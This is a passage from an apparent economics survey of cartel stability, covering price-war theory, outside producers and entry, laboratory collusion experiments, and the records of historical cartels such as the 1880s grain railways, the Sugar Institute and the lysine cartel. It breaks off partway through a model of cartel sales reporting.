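If Green and Porter are right, price wars follow unexpected falls in demand, and prices stay low for a while even after demand recovers. Under the theory that cartels cut prices in booms, prices are low while demand is high and rise again as soon as demand returns to normal. Green and Porter's price wars should also disappear where members get prompt and accurate figures on one another's sales, or where buyers open sealed bids in public. Price cuts in booms could continue there, because they don't depend on uncertainty about what other members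 are doing.

Output figures help distinguish a Green and Porter price war from a breakdown caused by cheating. Before a breakdown of that kind, some member's output should have risen above its quota, whereas in Green and Porter's equilibrium all members are still at their quotas when the price falls.

Low prices in a recession fit both Green and Porter's theory and Haltiwanger and Harrington's, in which prices fall because members can see the downturn coming. To tell the theories apart, a test has to separate surprises in demand from changes producers could have predicted, as researchers have tried to do with the railroad data. Both mechanisms may also operate in the same industry. Ellison expects collusion to remain harder in booms when members cannot see one another's actions, but whether that leads to lower agreed prices, more frequent price wars or both depends on the details of the model.

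## How outside producers and new entrants undo restraint in theory

A group that catches and punishes every cheat can still fail because of producers that never joined it. These outsiders sell at the price the group's restraint supports without limiting their own output. Private cartels sometimes break up over cheating, but Levenstein and Suslow concluded that entry by new producers and the difficulty of adjusting an agreement when conditions change are bigger threats.

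### A large group and a competitive fringe

Economists usually study outsiders with the dominant-firm model. A large firm, or a group acting as one, sets the price, and many small producers, called the competitive fringe, take that price as given. Each small producer expands output until one more unit would cost more to make than it would sell for. The dominant firm or group then supplies the remaining demand. *Leader, Or Just Dominant?* (von der Fehr, 2010) traces the model to Karl Forchheimer in 1908 and its present form to a 1940 article by Stigler.

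The elasticity of demand is the percentage by which sales fall when the price rises by 1 percent, and the elasticity of supply is the percentage by which output rises. For the group, what matters is the elasticity of demand for its own output:

group's elasticity = (market demand elasticity + outsiders' share × outsiders' supply elasticity) / group's share

Suppose a market buys 100 units, the group makes half of them, market demand has an elasticity of 0.2 and outsiders' supply has an elasticity of 0.3. If the price rises by 1 percent, buyers want 0.2 fewer units and outsiders make 0.15 more. The group therefore has to withdraw 0.35 of its 50 units, or 0.7 percent. If it makes only 30 of the 100 units, it has to withdraw 0.41 units, or about 1.4 percent of its output. The percentage doubles mainly because the group has less output to cut from.

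| Group's share of the market | Elasticity of demand for its output | Price rise if it cuts output by 1% | Change in its revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.2 | 5.0% | +4.0% |
| 70% | 0.4 | 2.4% | +1.4% |
| 50% | 0.7 | 1.4% | +0.4% |
| 30% | 1.4 | 0.7% | −0.3% |
| 15% | 3.0 | 0.3% | −0.7% |

At a 50 percent share, cutting output raises the group's revenue and lowers its production costs. At 30 percent, the group loses revenue, so a further cut is profitable only if the cost of making a unit is more than about 27 percent of its price. The last row could describe a swing producer, a member that varies its own output to hold the price while the others produce as they like. The other members then count as outsiders, and a swing producer with 15 percent of the market must cut its sales by 3 percent to raise the price by 1 percent.

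Golombek, Irarrazabal and Ma (2015), in *OPEC's market power*, applied the same formula to oil from 1986 to 2009. They estimated a long-run elasticity of 0.34 for world demand and 0.31 for supply from outside OPEC. With OPEC's share at around 40 percent, the elasticity of demand for OPEC's own oil is about 1.3. This figure depends on their assumption that OPEC uses its influence over price to maximise profit, because such a group would keep cutting output until that elasticity exceeded 1. When they assumed instead that OPEC took the price as given, their estimate of the demand elasticity was close to zero and had the wrong sign.

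### Why the gain from restraint shrinks with time

Both elasticities in the formula grow as buyers and outside producers get time to invest. Drivers take time to replace their cars after petrol prices rise, and an outside producer needs years to open a mine or an oilfield. *Electricity demand has not become more price-responsive* (2026), which pools more than three thousand estimates, puts the elasticity of electricity demand at 0.16 in the short run and 0.38 in the long run.

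For oil the gap may be wider. *Managing the Oil Market Under Misinformation* (2024) cites Baumeister and Peersman's finding that by 2010 the elasticities within a quarter had fallen to about 0.1 for demand and 0.05 for supply. For a group with 40 percent of the market, those figures give an elasticity of only 0.3. If the group cuts output by 1 percent, the price rises by about 3 percent at first but, on Golombek and colleagues' estimates, by less than 0.8 percent in the long run. This comparison is rough because the estimates come from different methods.

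A group can therefore do very well for a few years and conclude that the agreement works, even as the high price finances the outside capacity that will undo it. North Sea oil weakened OPEC in this way, and Brazilian tin weakened the International Tin Council. As outsiders expand, the group's share falls, which further raises the elasticity of demand it faces. Once outsiders have sunk money into a mine, they will usually keep it running even if the price drops back, so the group can't recover its position just by ending its restraint.

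Exhaustible resources are a partial exception. *Exhaustible resources and industrial structure* (Salant, 1976) models an oil market in which outsiders get a disproportionate share of the extra profit from a cartel but run out of oil first, eventually leaving the cartel as the only supplier. This does little for members who need revenue sooner, and it assumes that nobody finds more oil.

Von der Fehr points out that the fringe model assumes the group moves first and can commit itself. In a market where buyers pay 100 − Q and both sides have the same rising costs, a committed group makes 25 units, knowing that this will lead outsiders to produce less, and the price is 37.5. Once the outsiders have fixed their output, the group would rather make about 21. If everyone chooses at once, the group makes 20 and the price is 40. The competitive price is 33.3, so in both versions outsiders hold the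 price far below the monopoly level of 66.7. *A cartel-fringe model in a nonrenewable resource economy with many fringe firms* (2025) objects to treating all outsiders as one producer that ignores its own effect on the price, which would be irrational for a producer of that size.

### Would a member gain by leaving?

If outsiders do better than members, it is not obvious why anyone stays in. D'Aspremont, Jacquemin and colleagues (1983), in *On the stability of collusive price leadership*, split the question in two. A group is internally stable if no member would gain by leaving, and externally stable if no outsider would gain by joining. In both cases the producer allows for the effect of its own move on the price. (Some writers on bid-rigging use "external stability" for a cartel's protection from outside competition, which is a different idea.)

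In the earlier example, the price is 100 − Q and each unit costs 10. If three producers share the monopoly output equally, each earns 675. If one openly leaves, the other two act as a single producer and compete with it, and each side makes 30 units. The leaver then earns 900, while the two remaining members split 900 and earn 450 each. The group of three is therefore not internally stable. If the market has only two producers, each earns 1,012.5 inside the agreement and would earn only 900 by leaving, because nobody would be left to restrain output.

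The leaver earns 900, the same as a cheat would earn in its first round, because the two remaining members' best joint output happens to equal their old quotas. But a cheat loses its gain once the others find out, while the leaver, which acted openly, keeps earning 900 for as long as the other two keep cooperating.

The two remaining producers earn 450 each if they keep restricting output, less than the 506 each would earn with no agreement. If they abandon the agreement, the leaver's profit also drops to 506, and it would have done better to stay at 675. *Implementations of Cooperative Games Under Non-Cooperative Solution Concepts* (2024) makes the general point that a cartel of the whole industry can be stable if each member expects its departure to dissolve the rest, and unstable if it expects the rest to carry on. With three producers, the threat to dissolve is believable because the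 remaining two would gain by carrying it out, but this also means that a single departure ends all restraint.

D'Aspremont and colleagues proved that the fringe model always has a stable cartel if there are finitely many identical producers whose unit costs rise with output. A member that left would expand and push the price down, and at some cartel size the lower price would cost it as much as it gained from selling more. With infinitely many tiny producers, no cartel is stable, because one departure doesn't move the price.

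A stable group can achieve little. In the worked example, the stable group has exactly three members, however many more producers there are. With ten producers, the formulas imply that those three raise the price by about 2 percent. Their own profit rises by 2.3 percent and that of the seven outsiders by 4.7 percent. If all ten joined, price and profit would both rise by a third, but each producer would have a reason to leave.

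Members with little effect on the price should be the first to leave. This fits Havell's finding, in a thesis on cartel membership, that small firms in large cartels were the most likely to join and leave. However, cartels with more of this turnover had a lower risk of breakdown, so a small member's departure does not necessarily mean the cartel is about to collapse.

### Why four may be few and six many

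Selten (1973), in *A Simple Model of Imperfect Competition, Where 4 Are Few and 6 Are Many*, modeled a cartel whose members cannot cheat. Identical producers first decide simultaneously whether to take part in bargaining. Those that take part can agree on quotas. All producers then choose how much to make, but members cannot exceed their quotas.

In the running example, each member of a cartel of all n producers earns 2,025/n. A producer that stays out expects the others to fix their joint quota at 45 units. It then makes 22.5 units, sells them at 32.5 and earns 506. With three producers, a member earns 675, so everyone joins. With four, a member earns the same 506 as an outsider, and Selten's solution still has everyone joining. With five, a member earns only 405, so each producer would rather be the only one outside.

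| Producers | Chance that each one takes part | Chance of an effective cartel |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 | 100% | 100% |
| 5 | 53% | 22% |
| 6 | 19% | 1.3% |
| 7 | 24% | 1.0% |
| 8 | 11% | 0.06% |

A cartel is effective here if it raises its members' profit above what they would earn without an agreement. With five producers, such a cartel usually has four members and one outsider, and all five join only 4 percent of the time.

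Selten's result for three producers differs from the earlier calculation, in which leaving paid 900, because the order of moves is different. Selten's members fix binding quotas before the outsider chooses its output, so they can commit to 45 units and leave it less of the market. In the earlier calculation, the remaining members cut back to 30 units between them, and the outsider produces more. A group that can't commit to its output therefore faces a worse problem with outsiders than the group Selten described.

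The sharp drop after four also depends on treating all producers alike. With five producers, there are equilibria in which four join and one stays out, and none would gain by switching. Each member earns 253, compared with 225 under no agreement, while the outsider earns 506. Selten set these equilibria aside because no producer has more reason than another to accept the lower profit of a member. Real producers might settle who joins by size, history or talking first. Such equilibria also exist with more producers, but the members gain very little. With ten producers, six join and raise their profit by less than 1 percent.

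Selten expected most markets to have a dividing line between few and many producers, but thought its position would depend on the cost and demand curves. The prosecuted cartels that Davies and Olczak describe average six members, so four is not an upper limit. Still, a large industry can fail to form an effective agreement even when every promise is enforceable, because each producer hopes the others will restrict output.

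### Admitting, fighting or shutting out newcomers

Suppose a third producer enters a market where two producers have been earning 1,012.5 each by restricting output together. The pair can offer it a quota. With an even split, each of the three earns 675, which is more than the 450 or 506 that each member of the pair would otherwise earn. The newcomer may refuse if it thinks the pair will keep restricting output without it, since it could then earn 900. Even if the pair gives it a quota worth 900, they keep 562.5 each, so they should be willing to pay for its membership.

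An offer to admit newcomers is thus easy to believe, but for that reason it attracts more of them. If each producer must pay 200 per round to keep a plant, the market supports five producers without an agreement, and each earns 25 after that cost. If newcomers can count on an equal share of the monopoly profit, producers keep entering until there are ten, and each earns only 2.5. The agreement holds the price at 55, but its members earn less than they would have without it. Admission works better when something else limits the number of newcomers, such as a shortage of good ore deposits.

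The pair could instead try predation, selling at a loss or for no profit until the newcomer gives up. If they hold the price at 10, they earn nothing during the fight, instead of the 675 each they could have had by sharing. If the newcomer leaves for good after T rounds, the fight pays when δᵀ is at least two-thirds, where δ is the discount factor. This requires a discount factor of 0.67 for a one-round fight, 0.87 for three rounds and 0.96 for ten.

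An equally efficient newcomer has no reason to give up first, and if it does leave, someone else may buy its plant cheaply. The members must also agree on who bears the losses, and each would prefer that the others do the fighting. Predation is more believable against a rival that is short of cash or has higher costs, particularly if the rival's equipment has other uses. A group that expects many challengers may fight one to frighten the rest, but this runs into the chain-store paradox. *The Chain Store Paradox* (Selten, 1974), the working paper that set out the problem, uses limited rationality to explain why people don't behave as the theory prescribes.

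Barriers avoid this problem if they cost the members little to keep up. *Swimming in Dark Water* (2026) describes a road-building cartel in the Swiss canton of Ticino that forbade its members to sell asphalt to firms outside the agreement. Builders have to lay asphalt before it cools, so they need a mixing plant nearby, and only two plants supplied the local market. Two of the road builders jointly owned the smaller one. Refusing to sell gave up some asphalt sales but protected a much larger road-building business. A ban like this lasts only while outsiders can't build their own plant or do without the input.

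Governments can help a cartel control outsiders through tariffs, licences or a law that extends quotas to every producer. The cartel then doesn't have to threaten anything that would hurt its own members, and an outsider can't wait for it to back down. But a government can change its mind, and its rules don't apply abroad. Producers who sell on a world market need help from many governments at once, including some whose own producers would gain by staying out. A treaty that also includes the main buying countries could partly solve this problem, since they can limit imports from non-members, but they would be helping to keep prices up for their own consumers.

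## What laboratory markets show about numbers, talk and monitoring

The theory so far assumes that producers work out what is profitable and expect the others to do the same. Economists test this in laboratory markets, where participants, usually students, sit at separate computers and each run a simulated firm. They know how price depends on output and what a unit costs to produce. In each round they choose an output or a price, and they take home cash in proportion to their profit.

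Because the experimenter sets demand and costs in a laboratory market, anyone can calculate what a monopoly would charge and what firms would charge without an agreement, which is rarely possible for a real industry. The experimenter can also vary one factor at a time, such as the number of firms, whether they can talk or how clear their information is. The results include every market, even those where restraint fails immediately. *How Much Collusion. A Meta-Analysis On Oligopoly Experiments* draws on more than 100 papers and about 700 different settings.

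### Two firms and four firms

Huck, Normann and Oechssler (2004), in *Two are few and four are many*, ran about six markets each with two, three, four and five firms. The firms chose their output for 25 rounds and could not talk to each other. Horstmann (2016), in *Tacit Collusion in Oligopolies and Regulated Industries*, puts the results on a scale where 0 is the price expected without an agreement and 1 is the monopoly price. Pairs averaged 0.40, groups of three 0.03, groups of four 0.07 and groups of five −0.11. Pairs produced about 10 percent less than the output expected without an agreement, groups of three and four 1 or 2 percent less, and groups of five about 4 percent more. In the earlier two-producer example, the same restraint as the pairs showed would mean a total output of 54 units, compared with 60 without an agreement and 45 under monopoly.

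Other experiments support the claim that pairs show more restraint than groups of three, but they give weaker support to the claim that pairs collude. Horstmann lists eight sets of quantity-setting markets run with both two and three firms. Pairs were more restrained than groups of three in seven of the eight, but they held output below the no-agreement amount in only two.

Researchers have disagreed about whether adding a fourth firm reduces collusion. Horstmann pooled ten experiments on price and quantity competition and found that pairs were 26 to 35 percentage points more collusive than groups of three, with no difference between groups of three and four. In the journal version, *Number Effects and Tacit Collusion in Experimental Oligopolies* (2018), Horstmann, Krämer and Schnurr concluded instead that collusion falls with each added firm from two to four. More time does not seem to help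 larger groups sustain collusion. Oechssler, Roomets and Roth ran markets for 1,200 rounds because restraint had slowly emerged in an earlier experiment of that length. Their pairs became collusive, but none of their four-firm markets became permanently collusive.

The repeated-game model doesn't predict such a sharp break after two firms. The discount factor needed to sustain an agreement rises only from 0.53 for two firms to 0.57 for three and 0.61 for four. In *Market Concentration and Incentives to Collude in Cournot Oligopoly Experiments*, Hanaki and Masiliūnas (2021) tested whether the number of firms matters in itself or only because adding firms changes what each stands to gain. Their 360 participants played for 20 rounds. Under the usual rules, pairs produced 2 percent more than the no-agreement output and groups of four produced 30 percent more. In other markets, Hanaki and Masiliūnas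 changed the profit formula so that the gain from an agreement and the gain from cheating were the same at every group size. The difference then disappeared, with groups of two, three and four producing 98, 99 and 100 percent of the no-agreement output.

Mistakes may explain some of the usual effect. Participants could choose any output from 0 to 50, and in the four-firm markets the no-agreement output was 16 each, so careless choices were more likely to be too high than too low. Hanaki and Masiliūnas calculated that, with about as much error as their participants showed, average output would be 20.6. That is 29 percent above 16, nearly as large as the excess they observed.

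This fits the theory that larger groups struggle because each member has a smaller stake in restraint. But the markets with equalised incentives showed hardly any restraint at any size, so adding firms could not have reduced it much. Participants in pairs made collusive choices more often, in 5.8 rounds out of 20 against 3.0 in groups of four, but more aggressive choices by others offset this in the average.

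### What a minute of talk adds

In the models, a promise that nobody can enforce changes no one's incentives. Fonseca and Normann (2012), in *Explicit vs. tacit collusion*, tested whether such promises change behaviour. Their firms had no costs and set whole-number prices up to 100. The cheapest firm served all 300 simulated buyers, and firms that tied for cheapest split them. Six groups each of two, four, six and eight firms played 29 rounds without communicating, then 24 more with a minute of typed chat before each round.

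| Firms | Discount factor needed | Average price without talk | Average price with talk | Last five rounds with talk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 50.4 | 93.5 | 90.6 |
| 4 | 0.75 | 6.0 | 81.3 | 63.0 |
| 6 | 0.83 | 2.5 | 65.0 | 58.6 |
| 8 | 0.88 | 1.1 | 55.2 | 38.7 |

All 24 groups charged more once they could talk. In theory, groups of eight firms should not have been able to collude, because they need at least a 0.88 chance that the game will continue, and participants knew that the chance after the 20th round of each phase was only 5/6, or about 0.83. However, prices in the groups of eight were falling over time, so the theory may describe where prices were heading better than where they started.

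Talk helped firms settle on a price. Fourteen of the 24 groups agreed on 100 and kept to it in the first round with chat, whereas no group reached a common price of 100 without chat. Talk also helped firms recover from cheating. In 19 cases a firm undercut an agreed price of 100 by charging 99, and in eight of those the market price was still at least 99 in the next round. One cheat apologised and offered to compensate its partner by charging 100 the next time while the partner charged 99.

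Participants often left cheating unpunished, as Farrell and Maskin's objection implies they would, but the agreements frequently survived. Fonseca and Normann also cite an experiment by Cooper and Kühn in which price agreements were more common when participants could renegotiate.

Forgiveness worked less well in one group of eight. The group had held the price at 100 for twelve rounds when a member charged 99, apologised and was not punished. Some members undercut again in each of the next three rounds, while others made threats and then relented. Two members eventually resorted to charging zero, but the group never recovered, and the price averaged 38 over the last seven rounds.

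Talk can continue to have an effect after it stops. Six more groups of four could chat in the first phase but not in the second. They averaged 67 in the silent phase, compared with 6 for groups of four that had not yet talked. Other groups of four that stayed silent in both phases averaged 3 and then 6, so practice alone does not explain the difference. If real cartels behave this way, courts that measure the damage by how far prices fall after a cartel ends will underestimate it.

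The evidence on who gains most from talking is mixed. In Fonseca and Normann's markets, talk raised the price by 75 for four firms, but by only 43 for two and 54 for eight. In *Why Factors Facilitating Collusion May Not Predict Cartel Occurrence* (Fonseca, Li and Normann, 2018), firms chose output instead of price, in groups of two, four and six. With talk, the number of firms made no significant difference, so the gain from talking kept rising with numbers. In both experiments pairs gained least, because they already did fairly well without talking. Silent collusion in the laboratory is mostly confined to pairs. Two firms that can collude without meeting have less reason to risk a meeting, which may be why prosecuted cartels, such as those in Davies and Olczak's sample, are on average much larger.

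The effect of talk on prices also depends on what firms say. Freitag, Roux and Thoni (2020), in *Communication and Market Sharing*, found that prices rose only slightly when firms could exchange hard information, which others can verify, but rose substantially with soft information, which they can't. This is hard to explain if a cartel's main problem is catching cheats, as Stigler thought, but easier if the harder part is agreeing on a plan. In an experiment at the University of Potsdam, Andres found that talk raised prices only if participants were very explicit about how the cartel would behave. The effect vanished when a participant openly distanced itself from the conversation.

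### Clear and noisy signals

Aoyagi and Fréchette (2009), in *Collusion as public monitoring becomes noisy*, had pairs of students choose between low and high output. Each earned 25 points if both chose low and 16 if both chose high. If only one chose high, that student earned 28 and the other 15. After each round, the game had a 90 percent chance of continuing. Both players saw a number instead of each other's choices. The number varied randomly around an average of 20 if both had chosen low, 18 if one had and 16 if neither had. Players learned their earnings only when the game ended, so they could not use them to work out each other's choices during play.

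The table shows the share of the possible gain from cooperation that players achieved, with earnings of 16 per round counted as 0 percent and 25 as 100 percent. The theoretical column gives the share achieved in the best equilibrium in which both players follow the same rule and respond only to what both can see.

| What players saw | Standard deviation of the noise | Best in theory | Achieved |
|---|---|---|---|
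| The other's choice | 0 | 100% | 85% |
| A number with low noise | 1.4 | 95% | 77% |
| A number with medium noise | 5.7 | 49% | 70% |
| A number with high noise | 14.1 | 0% | 47% |
| Nothing | – | 0% | 27% |
| The other's choice, with a new partner every round | 0 | 0% | 42% |

Cooperation fell with each increase in noise, as the theory predicts. At high noise, players with a lasting partner cooperated about as little as players who met a new partner every round. As players gained experience over successive games, cooperation rose in the three conditions where an equilibrium could support it and fell in the other three, also as the theory predicts.

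Cooperation levels fit the theory less well. Players with clear signals fell short of the best equilibrium, while those with noisy signals did better than theory allows. This is partly because Aoyagi and Fréchette chose payoffs that favour cooperation. Cheating gains a player only 3 points and then loses them 9 in every later round, so with perfect monitoring a discount factor of 0.25 would be enough to sustain cooperation. In an experiment by Dal Bó with different payoffs, cooperation between players who met only once fell to about 5 percent.

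In most conditions, the rule that best fitted players' choices was to hold back if the latest number was above a cutoff and to produce more if it was below. They therefore returned to restraint as soon as the signal recovered, instead of using the grim trigger or a price war of fixed length. Aoyagi, Bhaskar and Fréchette (2019), in *The Impact of Monitoring in Infinitely Repeated Games*, found that strategies were more complicated and more lenient under noise than under perfect monitoring. Players sustained cooperation even when each saw a different noisy signal. Leniency makes cheating safer, but it also reduces the profits lost to false alarms, which are large in Green and Porter's cartels.

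In theory, when cartel members can see what the others did, responding faster strengthens the threat of retaliation against cheating, but experiments offer little support for this. Aoyagi and Fréchette report that Cason and Khan found no significant difference in contributions to a shared fund when players learned of one another's choices late instead of at once. Horstmann compared markets with separate rounds of about 30 seconds each to markets where firms could change price or output at any moment. Although firms could see everything their rivals did, profits were more collusive with separate rounds, the opposite of what Horstmann had expected. In theory, speed can also harm collusion when prices are noisy, because members who react quickly may punish one another after too few signals. Bigoni, Potters and Spagnolo, in *Flexibility and Collusion with Imperfect Monitoring*, varied how long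 two producers had to wait before changing their output, and found that the advantage of reacting quickly disappears when prices are noisy.

### Students, small stakes and no outsiders

Fonseca and Normann's participants earned an average of £13.71 for about an hour. A manager deciding whether to break a cartel has far more at stake, and it isn't obvious whether that makes restraint easier or harder. There is little evidence on managers, but in an experiment by Waichman and colleagues, included in Horstmann's collection, they held back slightly more than students, though they still did not collude. Managers playing in groups of two or three without communicating produced 1 or 2 percent more than the no-agreement output, while students produced 4 to 9 percent more.

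Details of presentation can also affect the results. Hanaki and Masiliūnas numbered the possible outputs from low to high for half the participants in their equalised markets, and from high to low for the rest. Reversing the numbering changed output by about 9 percent of the no-agreement amount, whereas going from two firms to four changed it by less than 2 percent. When many laboratories reproduce an effect, its direction is therefore better evidence than its size in any one of them.

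Each firm in these experiments is also a single person, with no sales staff who might disobey orders and undercut the agreed price. Firms have equal costs, so they have little to argue about when they divide the market. Every firm takes part in the chat and no new firm can enter, so the experiments can test whether cheating breaks up a cartel but not whether outsiders do.

Experimenters can roughly imitate antitrust law by fining participants who fix prices. *Choosing between explicit cartel formation and tacit collusion* used machine learning to sort chat messages by topic and found that participants who faced fines were much less likely to discuss price fixing openly. Average prices were lower where the talk was less explicit. Fines thus seem to work partly by making it harder to agree on a plan, as well as by making collusion riskier. However, these fines only reduce a participant's earnings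 for the day, while real price-fixers may go to prison.

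## What the internal records of private cartels show

Few cartels have left enough records to reconstruct how their members monitored one another. Three sets are unusually good: weekly figures from a railway cartel of the 1880s, one executive's notes on a sugar refiners' association, and evidence the European Commission gathered on chemical cartels of the 1990s.

### The railways that carried grain from Chicago

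The Joint Executive Committee was a legal cartel that set the rates for shipping grain by rail from Chicago to the East Coast. Its three founding railways hired a consultant, Albert Fink, to run it. Ellison (2022) explains in a lecture that Fink announced an official rate each week and had people count the loaded cars leaving Chicago. The members therefore knew how much grain each had carried, but not whether a rival had won the traffic with a secret discount. In Green and Porter's model, by contrast, firms can see the price but not their rivals' quantities.

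Porter (1983), in *A Study of Cartel Stability*, used 328 weeks of data, from January 1880 to April 1886, to test whether railroads alternated between restraint and price wars, or whether changes in demand and costs could explain every movement in rates. Winter ice on the Great Lakes helped to distinguish between the two explanations. Ships carried grain more cheaply than trains but could not sail when the lakes froze, so the thaw reduced demand for rail transport without changing the cost of running a train.

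Porter identified the price wars partly from press reports, according to which the railways cooperated in 203 of the 328 weeks. He doubted these reports, so he also used a statistical method that assumes each week's rate follows one of two pricing rules and finds the rules that best fit the observed rates and tonnages. It classified 246 weeks as cooperative. Mariuzzo and Walsh (2013), in *Commodity Market Dynamics and the Joint Executive Committee, 1880–1886*, later checked this against an 1893 Senate report, which shows the cartel charging the recommended rate in 251 weeks.

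The official rate averaged about 28 cents per hundred pounds in cooperative weeks and 16 cents in price wars. After allowing for demand and costs, Porter estimated that cooperative rates were about 72 percent higher, according to Ellison, and Mariuzzo and Walsh got 87 percent when they replicated his work. The gap is only about 45 percent when price wars are identified from press reports, presumably because the reports misdate some of them. At the start of the first war the rate dropped from 35 cents to 16 in a week, which no plausible fall in costs could explain.

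A cartel that kept failing and reviving would also produce two levels of pricing, so that pattern alone cannot confirm Green and Porter's theory. Ellison (1994), in *Theories of Cartel Stability and the Joint Executive Committee*, therefore looked at what started the price wars. He let the chance of cooperation depend on whether the railways had cooperated the week before. He estimated that about 97 percent of cooperative weeks and about 93 percent of price-war weeks were followed by another of the same kind. This implies that price wars lasted 14 weeks on average, with about 38 weeks of cooperation between them.

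Ellison also resolved a puzzle in Porter's results. Porter had estimated the elasticity of demand at 0.8, which would mean the cartel could have raised revenue by charging more and carrying less. Ellison took into account that unusually high or low demand tends to persist from week to week, and estimated 1.8. At that elasticity, cooperative rates were close to what a monopoly would have charged.

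Since the railways could see quantities, the signs of cheating would have been an unusually large share for one railway or unexpectedly heavy traffic overall. Price wars were somewhat more likely after either sign, but the results were only marginally significant, and there were just 8 to 11 wars to study. The measured increase was also too small to deter cheating. Ellison says in the lecture that a railway that cheated might gain 10 percent in market share while raising the chance of a war by only a few percent. Either Fink was too reluctant to start wars, or he relied on a sign that Ellison's variables capture poorly. Ellison also found periods when demand was suspiciously high for the official rate, which suggests that some railways were giving secret discounts, contrary to Green and Porter's theory.

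Mariuzzo and Walsh compared Ellison's triggers with a new one, the difference between the corn price New York traders had expected and the actual price. The cartel was more likely to break down after corn prices turned out higher than expected. The approach of the lakes' predictable opening or closing did not predict breakdowns, but it did affect profit margins, which were higher when demand was about to grow and lower when it was about to fall, as in Haltiwanger and Harrington's model. So one theory may explain when this cartel broke down, and another may explain how it set prices while it held together.

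The corn result supports Green and Porter less directly than it first appears to, because in their model a price war follows weak demand, and here it followed a boom. Mariuzzo and Walsh's explanation is that each railway saw a boom it had not profited from and could not tell whether its rivals had. That makes sense when prices are secret, but the weekly figures cannot confirm that the railways reasoned this way. Rotemberg and Saloner also expected cartels to have trouble in booms, but their theory does not explain why a war would last 14 weeks.

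Other explanations do not involve false alarms. *The JEC Revisited* attributes the breakdowns to the railways' heavy debts and compares the railways with the express companies of the period, which were all creditors and whose cartel had no breakdowns. This comparison is weak evidence because it covers only two industries, which differed in more than debt. Lobato and Walsh, in *Cartel Stability and the Joint Executive Committee, 1880-1886*, modeled a cartel that expects a large and lasting fall in demand when the lakes open, and showed that it cannot sustain the full monopoly price beforehand. The best-supported finding is that the railway cartel repeatedly returned to high prices after a price war, so a price war need not mean that an agreement is finished.

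### The sugar refiners who held hearings

The best source on what cartel members said to each other is a set of notes by Louis Placé, vice president of a mid-sized sugar refiner in Philadelphia. His firm belonged to the Sugar Institute, a trade association that fourteen companies formed in December 1927. Together they had nearly all the cane sugar refining capacity in the United States. Placé wrote more than 500 pages about the Institute's meetings between January 1929 and mid-1930. Only about six colleagues read the notes, and he later testified that he regularly destroyed such records, so they are very frank.

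The Sugar Institute made rules of trade that exposed price cuts, but it never fixed prices, quotas or market shares, according to Genesove and Mullin in *The Sugar Institute Learns to Organize Information Exchange*. The refiners already announced their prices publicly and matched one another's cuts, often within minutes, so a firm could win customers only with a secret discount. It could disguise the discount as a low price for water-damaged sugar, easy credit, cheap storage or a late delivery date, and the Institute regulated all of these. When large buyers in Buffalo asked for delivery by barge, even at the higher rail rate, the Institute refused because barge freight made discounts too easy to hide.

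The refiners' margin over variable cost rose from about 3 percent of the price in the three years before the Institute to between 7 and 8 percent in its first two years. Outsiders gained market share, as the dominant-firm model predicts. Foreign refined sugar, nearly all of it Cuban, rose from 2.5 percent of American consumption in 1927 to almost 15 percent in 1933, and Congress then limited it. The Supreme Court ruled against most of the Institute's practices in 1936, but margins stayed above 7 percent for the rest of the decade, so the Institute may not have been the only cause of the higher margins.

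Genesove and Mullin (2001), in *Rules, Communication, and Collusion*, used Placé's notes to study how the refiners dealt with cheating, which was common. One refiner overpaid truckers, who then worked a few hours "free" for favoured customers, and another knowingly sold to a dummy company acting for a banned broker. The Institute had its own investigators, and members brought accusations to the weekly meetings, where the accused could answer them.

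Some accusations turned out to be disagreements about the rules. American, the largest refiner, accused a rival, Federal, of secretly cutting its price by loading barges for free. Federal replied that it sold sugar "free on board", which literally meant that loading was included. Other accusations were mistakes. An investigator produced an invoice that seemed to prove a sale to the same banned broker, but Placé decided it was only part of the seller's bookkeeping. He still suspected the broker would end up with the sugar.

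Punishment was usually mild. A sugar refiner caught breaking the rules would confess, or more often blame its broker, and then stop, and the matter ended there. If a violation was open or prolonged, the other refiners typically copied it. They matched cuts in freight rates and answered lax enforcement of delivery dates with equally lax enforcement. They didn't respond by cutting the price of sugar, although a broader punishment should deter cheating better. The only threat to have the whole code suspended came from one refiner in the South, where refiners were breaking many rules at once, and it covered only the Texas territory.

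The hearings also slowed retaliation. A refiner that retaliated alone might look like a cheater, so it needed evidence and the support of the others. When a refiner named Godchaux secretly broke rules in response to a competitor's violations, the others objected that it had no right to do so unless it acted openly.

Genesove and Mullin think the refiners' sales system helps to explain this caution. Independent brokers earned a commission on every sale, so they had an even stronger reason than the refiners to offer secret discounts. Brokers could therefore break the rules without a refiner's approval, and the refiner could not easily tell them to compete hard one week and hold back the next. Unlike Green and Porter's producers, the sugar refiners tolerated some cheating so that they would rarely punish the innocent.

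The grim trigger is therefore a poor description of what these refiners did, though it may be closer to what they feared would happen if cheating spread. Genesove and Mullin found no case in the notes of refiners bargaining their way out of a punishment, as Farrell and Maskin argued that members who can talk will do, and nobody proposed meeting less often. But a punishment that only matches the offence does its victims little harm, so the refiners may never have been tempted to cancel one.

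In the bromine industry, a written agreement between Dow Chemical and the German cartel similarly provided for tit-for-tat responses. In *Do Price Wars Facilitate Collusion?*, Levenstein studied the bromine cartel's papers from 1885 to 1914 and found that several factors from repeated-game models mattered to its success, including the discount rate, what members could observe, and how well they could design rewards and punishments.

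### Cartels that made the over-seller pay

Unlike the sugar refiners, several later cartels had an easy way to shift sales from one firm to another. *Private Monitoring and Communication in Cartels* (Harrington and Skrzypacz, 2011) describes the five lysine producers that ran a worldwide cartel until mid-1995. Their quotas for 1992 ranged from 6,000 tons for Cheil to 73,500 for Ajinomoto. Each company telephoned or mailed its monthly sales to an Ajinomoto executive, who prepared a scorecard for the quarterly meetings. A company that had sold more than its quota had to buy lysine from those that had sold less.

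The citric acid cartel of 1991 to 1995 worked in much the same way, with Swiss auditors checking the reports. In November 1991 its members decided that Haarmann and Reimer, the largest of them, should buy 7,000 tons from Archer Daniels Midland. Members of the vitamins cartels also used compensation, and met quarterly to compare their market shares with their quotas. Purchases between members attracted little suspicion because producers of these goods often bought from one another anyway. Compensation dates back at least to the International Steel Agreement of 1926, under which a country paid 4 dollars for each ton above its quota and received 2 dollars for each ton below.

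A firm that must pay for high sales has an obvious reason to hide them. Ajinomoto concealed 3,500 tons from the lysine cartel's auditors, almost 5 percent of its 1992 quota, and Cheil admitted giving the others misleading figures. Yet most of these cartels had no independent check, and Harrington and Skrzypacz wanted to explain how they could work at all. In their model neither prices nor sales are public, and each round has five steps:

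1. Each firm charges the agreed price.
2. Each learns its own sales, which depend partly on luck.
3. All report their sales at the same time.
4. Each pays a fixed amount, z, for every unit it reported, and the others share the payment equally.
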